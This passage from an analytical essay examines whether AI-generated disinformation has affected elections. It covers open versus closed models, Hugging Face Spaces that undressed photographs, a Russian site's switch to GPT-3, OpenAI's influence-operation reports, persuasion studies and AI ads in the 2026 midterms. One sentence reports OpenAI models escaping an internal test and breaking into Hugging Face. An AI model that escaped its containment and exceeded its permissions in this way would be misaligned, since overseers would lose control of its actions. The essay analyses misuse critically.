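After an abuse, a company that hosts a voice cloner can identify the account that made the recording and close it. If the person behind the Biden call had used a downloaded model, there would have been no account to close. Solaiman and her 2025 co-authors acknowledge that locally run models are "less monitorable or not monitorable", and that malicious actors can adapt them unobserved. They suggest that removing a model from hosting platforms can limit access to it, but such removals often don't last. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is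 Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai, another hosting site, banned models that imitate real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Closed models have failures too, as the consent checks on voice cloning show. Solaiman and colleagues also note that fine-tuning, where the company allows it, can override a closed model's safeguards. So her distinction is useful, but it answers only part of the question. Access mostly determines how many people can make a convincing fake, but openness has a good deal to do with whether anyone can trace those people or cut them off afterwards, and on that point the critics of open models have the better case.

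Solaiman's employer, Hugging Face, also has a stake in the answer because hosting open models is a large part of its work. She may still be right, but that stake is a reason to apply the scepticism she recommended to the Lords. The commercial stakes were plain in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models with downloadable weights. AI safety advocates were especially worried about these models because users can sometimes remove the guardrails.

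A case that month also tested the access argument, though it concerned sexual images and not elections. Hugging Face's Spaces feature lets visitors run AI tools in a web browser. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics reports giving nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces a photograph of a clothed woman and a six-word prompt. Seven of them undressed her. WIRED reported the findings on 28 July. Two days later Margaret Hassan (2026), the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive for an explanation. She also cited a review of nearly 500 Spaces, in which only 3% showed signs of checking their output and none checked what users asked for. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), who wrote the AI Forensics report, caution that they relied partly on a language model to judge results and did not examine private Spaces.

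These findings support Solaiman's view of how misuse happens. The visitors needed only a browser and did not have to download anything or know how to run a model. But if easy access is the main danger, much of the responsibility falls on whoever provides it, in this case Hugging Face. According to Hassan's letter, the company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers, but said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that tests the apps and automatically identifies those able to produce such images. This differs from the two measures Hugging Face had ruled out, and it would let a host act before anyone misused an app.

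Solaiman has made no known statement on the 2026 US midterms. Hugging Face lists its submissions to policymakers up to March 2026, and none of their titles mentions elections. Her writing and interviews from 2023 to 2025 do not discuss the 2020 or 2022 US elections either.

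## What has later evidence shown about AI disinformation and elections?

There is now good evidence that propagandists use AI, and some evidence that AI-generated text can persuade people. There is much less evidence that AI has changed an election.

Synthetic media played very little part in the 2020 US election. A Russian operation exposed that September posed as an independent news outlet and gave its invented editors computer-generated faces. But it paid real freelancers, who did not know who they were working for, to write its articles. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 three months earlier and was still choosing who could use it.

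### A propaganda site before and after

The best record of a switch to AI comes from DC Weekly, a website that looked like an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation (an organised, usually covert effort to shift what a public believes). In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, it copied stories word for word, mainly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day, it still took facts and quotations from other outlets but used new wording.

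The operators carelessly left evidence of their methods in the articles. One early article carried a note that GPT-3 had generated it. Others included leftover instructions to the model, such as to be cynical about NATO and the US government, or to favour Republicans and Donald Trump. The operators also had the model score other outlets' stories for importance, presumably to decide which ones to rewrite.

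Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used its busier months as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the change. They cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

The site could also draw on more sources. Previously it needed stories that already had the right slant, but now it could take a Fox News report, or translate one from Russian state media, and have the model add the slant. A measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the researchers call it almost double. The measure averages how many subjects each article mixes, so it is only an indirect guide to the range of topics across the whole site.

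Most of these articles were filler that made the site look like a working newsroom, which helped disguise more than a dozen carefully crafted false stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one of these stories, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The 2.4-fold increase therefore mostly measures how much filler the operators could produce, rather than how many false stories they could get people to repeat.

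### What OpenAI has caught

AI developers can see some of this activity because operators type their plans into the product. OpenAI has published reports on such users since 2024. It rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which its investigator Ben Nimmo devised before joining the company. The scale runs from 1 to 6, where 1 is a campaign that stays on one platform and finds no audience beyond its own accounts. Most campaigns OpenAI has tracked rate 1 or 2.

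Two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) are typical. Fake accounts on X posted comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills or attacked American tariffs. Hardly anyone responded to either campaign, and OpenAI rated the tariff campaign a 1. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the subject because it needs data centres, and readers could conclude from the report that opposition to them is a Chinese invention. OpenAI does acknowledge that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had.

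A more elaborate Russian effort promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community with an index of national sovereignty that favored Russia. The campaign used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts advertising the institute. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. The posts got few views, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of category 3.

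The campaigns that went further placed their material in real news outlets. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to translate and expand articles critical of the United States. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published them in Spanish, at least one as sponsored content. OpenAI rated the campaign a 4 because it reached mainstream media, but could not tell how many people read the articles.

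In October 2026 the company reported two more such campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. In the first, Russians ran a fake think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, its local staff wrote most of what it published and apparently didn't know who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and for scripts for audio recordings.

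Some of the recordings spread. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence*, describes one in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim.

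The incident that spread furthest needed little AI. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians told their superiors that they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from the country. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign a 5.

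The second campaign was Iranian and received a 4. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and got almost 100 pieces into about a dozen outlets. Most of the outlets were small, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Another was less impressive because it was the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can post without review. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got little attention.

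Johnson calls these the first campaigns that OpenAI has considered high-impact, but the company had given the Chinese articles a 4 20 months earlier. The scale also measures only how far a claim spreads. A government's denial of a rumour counts as a sign of impact, but it shows only that officials were worried, not that anyone believed the rumour.

### What made the difference

Across these cases, the use of AI does not explain which campaigns found an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some posts from one AI-generated batch received tens of thousands of views, while others received almost none. The difference more likely came from the popularity of the accounts that posted them. In a 2024 NPR story carried by LAist, Nimmo likewise said that AI helps with volume and translation but not with distribution, the main challenge. Solaiman holds the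 same view.

The Iranian campaign complicates this, because better text helped it reach readers. Its operators went through editors, who accepted the articles because they were well written. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. The campaign is also evidence against treating text as a lesser problem than cloned voices, as Solaiman tends to do, although the Bolivian recording shows that fake audio works too.

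OpenAI can report only the misuse it catches on its own models. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described a wider programme with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. The public cases are therefore a sample of operators who were careless or preferred an American product, and nobody knows how many others there are.

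### Does the text persuade readers?

The Cornell experiments with GPT-2 found that people could think a story credible without changing their political views. Later experiments on propaganda found larger effects. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues had GPT-3 write its own versions of articles from real Russian and Iranian covert campaigns. They asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim. About 24% of those who read nothing agreed, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version.

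Wack and colleagues ran a similar test on DC Weekly. They showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the site switched to AI and ten from after. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible with either set. Since the older articles were copied from other outlets, GPT-3 was roughly as persuasive as professional partisan writers. With 880 people, though, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

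These results fit with the Cornell ones better than they seem to, because people are much easier to persuade on a question they have never considered. Kreps and her co-authors asked about immigration levels and a border wall, on which most Americans had long since made up their minds, while the propaganda experiments asked about the specific claim the reader had just seen argued.

Chatbots can do more to persuade people than articles can, because they answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their prompts increased it by up to 27%. The same methods made the models less accurate, because the models persuaded largely by making many factual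 claims.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters who opposed a candidate by about 10 points.

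These experiments don't show that a campaign could move voters by as much. Participants are paid to read to the end, and they answer questions minutes later without hearing from the other side. A propagandist first has to find readers. If 20,000 people finish a planted article and it raises agreement with its claim by 20 percentage points, 4,000 more people will believe that one claim. Some of them will soon forget it, and few will vote differently because of it.

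Conversations are even harder to arrange, because a voter has to agree to argue about politics with a stranger's chatbot. Persuading people through an assistant they use every day would be easier, but the company that runs it is much better placed to do that than a foreign troll farm.

An experiment with one article can also understate the effect of a campaign, because people tend to believe what they have heard several times, a tendency psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) describes how campaigns exploit this by posting one message repeatedly from many accounts. Identical copies are easy to spot, but a language model can reword each one so they look like many people independently saying the same thing.

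### The 2024 elections

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that people had overestimated the effect of AI on the 2024 elections. Their main reason was that votes are hard to change, with or without AI. Most voters have settled loyalties and pay limited attention to politics. They already see far more material than they can take in, so producing more adds little to what they read. People who wanted false stories that suited their views could also find plenty before AI.

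Meta similarly reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. But this counts only what fact-checkers selected and recognised as AI-made, and they can easily miss text posted under invented names. The figure is therefore poor evidence about AI-written text, though it is decent evidence about well-known fakes.

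The main reply to Simon and Altay is that effects may exist where nobody has looked. Researchers cannot study an operation that nobody has identified, and even well-documented operations are hard to assess. Russia's Internet Research Agency had about 400 staff and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025). The agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, and researchers still disagree about what difference it made.

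Effects on small elections are also easy to overlook. If a fake call like the one in Biden's voice kept 200 people at home, it would not affect a presidential race, but it could decide a council seat, and fewer reporters would be there to notice. Trust might also decline slowly over several elections, which a study of any one of them would miss.

These are good reasons not to be certain, but they explain only how an effect could have stayed hidden and are not evidence that there was one. Simon and Altay have the better case about the 2024 elections. Their argument applies less well to later elections, because the models have improved a great deal and the people using them have changed.

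### The 2026 midterms

In 2026, campaigns were the heaviest visible users of AI in American elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found that less than $50,000 was spent on AI-generated ads in 2024. It had counted at least 164 such ads in the 2026 cycle by 4 September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By 11 October there were 220, with $137 million spent on them, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Spending finally reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

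The total covers spending on promoting the ads, not on making them with AI. It includes ads that are only partly AI-made, and that part can be harmless, such as a handshake scene that would otherwise have come from a stock library. The total shows that campaigns have stopped avoiding the technology, but not how much of the money went to deceptive ads.

Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending up to 11 October. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to accept AI ads because their leaders have backed the technology.

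Over 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose that they used AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute much of this to a patchwork of state laws. The Associated Press found that having a law did not always ensure disclosure (Goldin, *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). But a missing label is a poor measure of deception, because an AI-generated handshake misleads nobody about anything that matters even if it is unlabelled, and viewers can still get a false impression of a speaker from a fake speech that is labelled.

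An ad from the Texas Senate race is a harder case. Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender that he never gave. Talarico called it lying. Some viewers probably took the ad as a joke because of the crayon, but the monologue is more troubling because a viewer could easily believe he had said something like it.

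Even so, unlike the Russian and Iranian campaigns, Paxton's campaign posted the ad under his own name, so voters knew who was attacking Talarico, and he could answer. The Bolivian government had to deny a recording when it could not identify who had made it.

No known study has measured how the 2026 ads affected voters. Ridout thinks they may influence people who know they are looking at AI, and that others may decide to believe nothing. These are plausible expert predictions rather than results. Election returns cannot isolate the ads' effect, since the candidates who bought the most AI ads also differed from their opponents in money, party and much else. Researchers could test the effect fairly by showing some voters an ad with a fabricated speech and others the same attack made by a narrator, then asking both groups some weeks later what they believed about the candidate and how they had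 voted.
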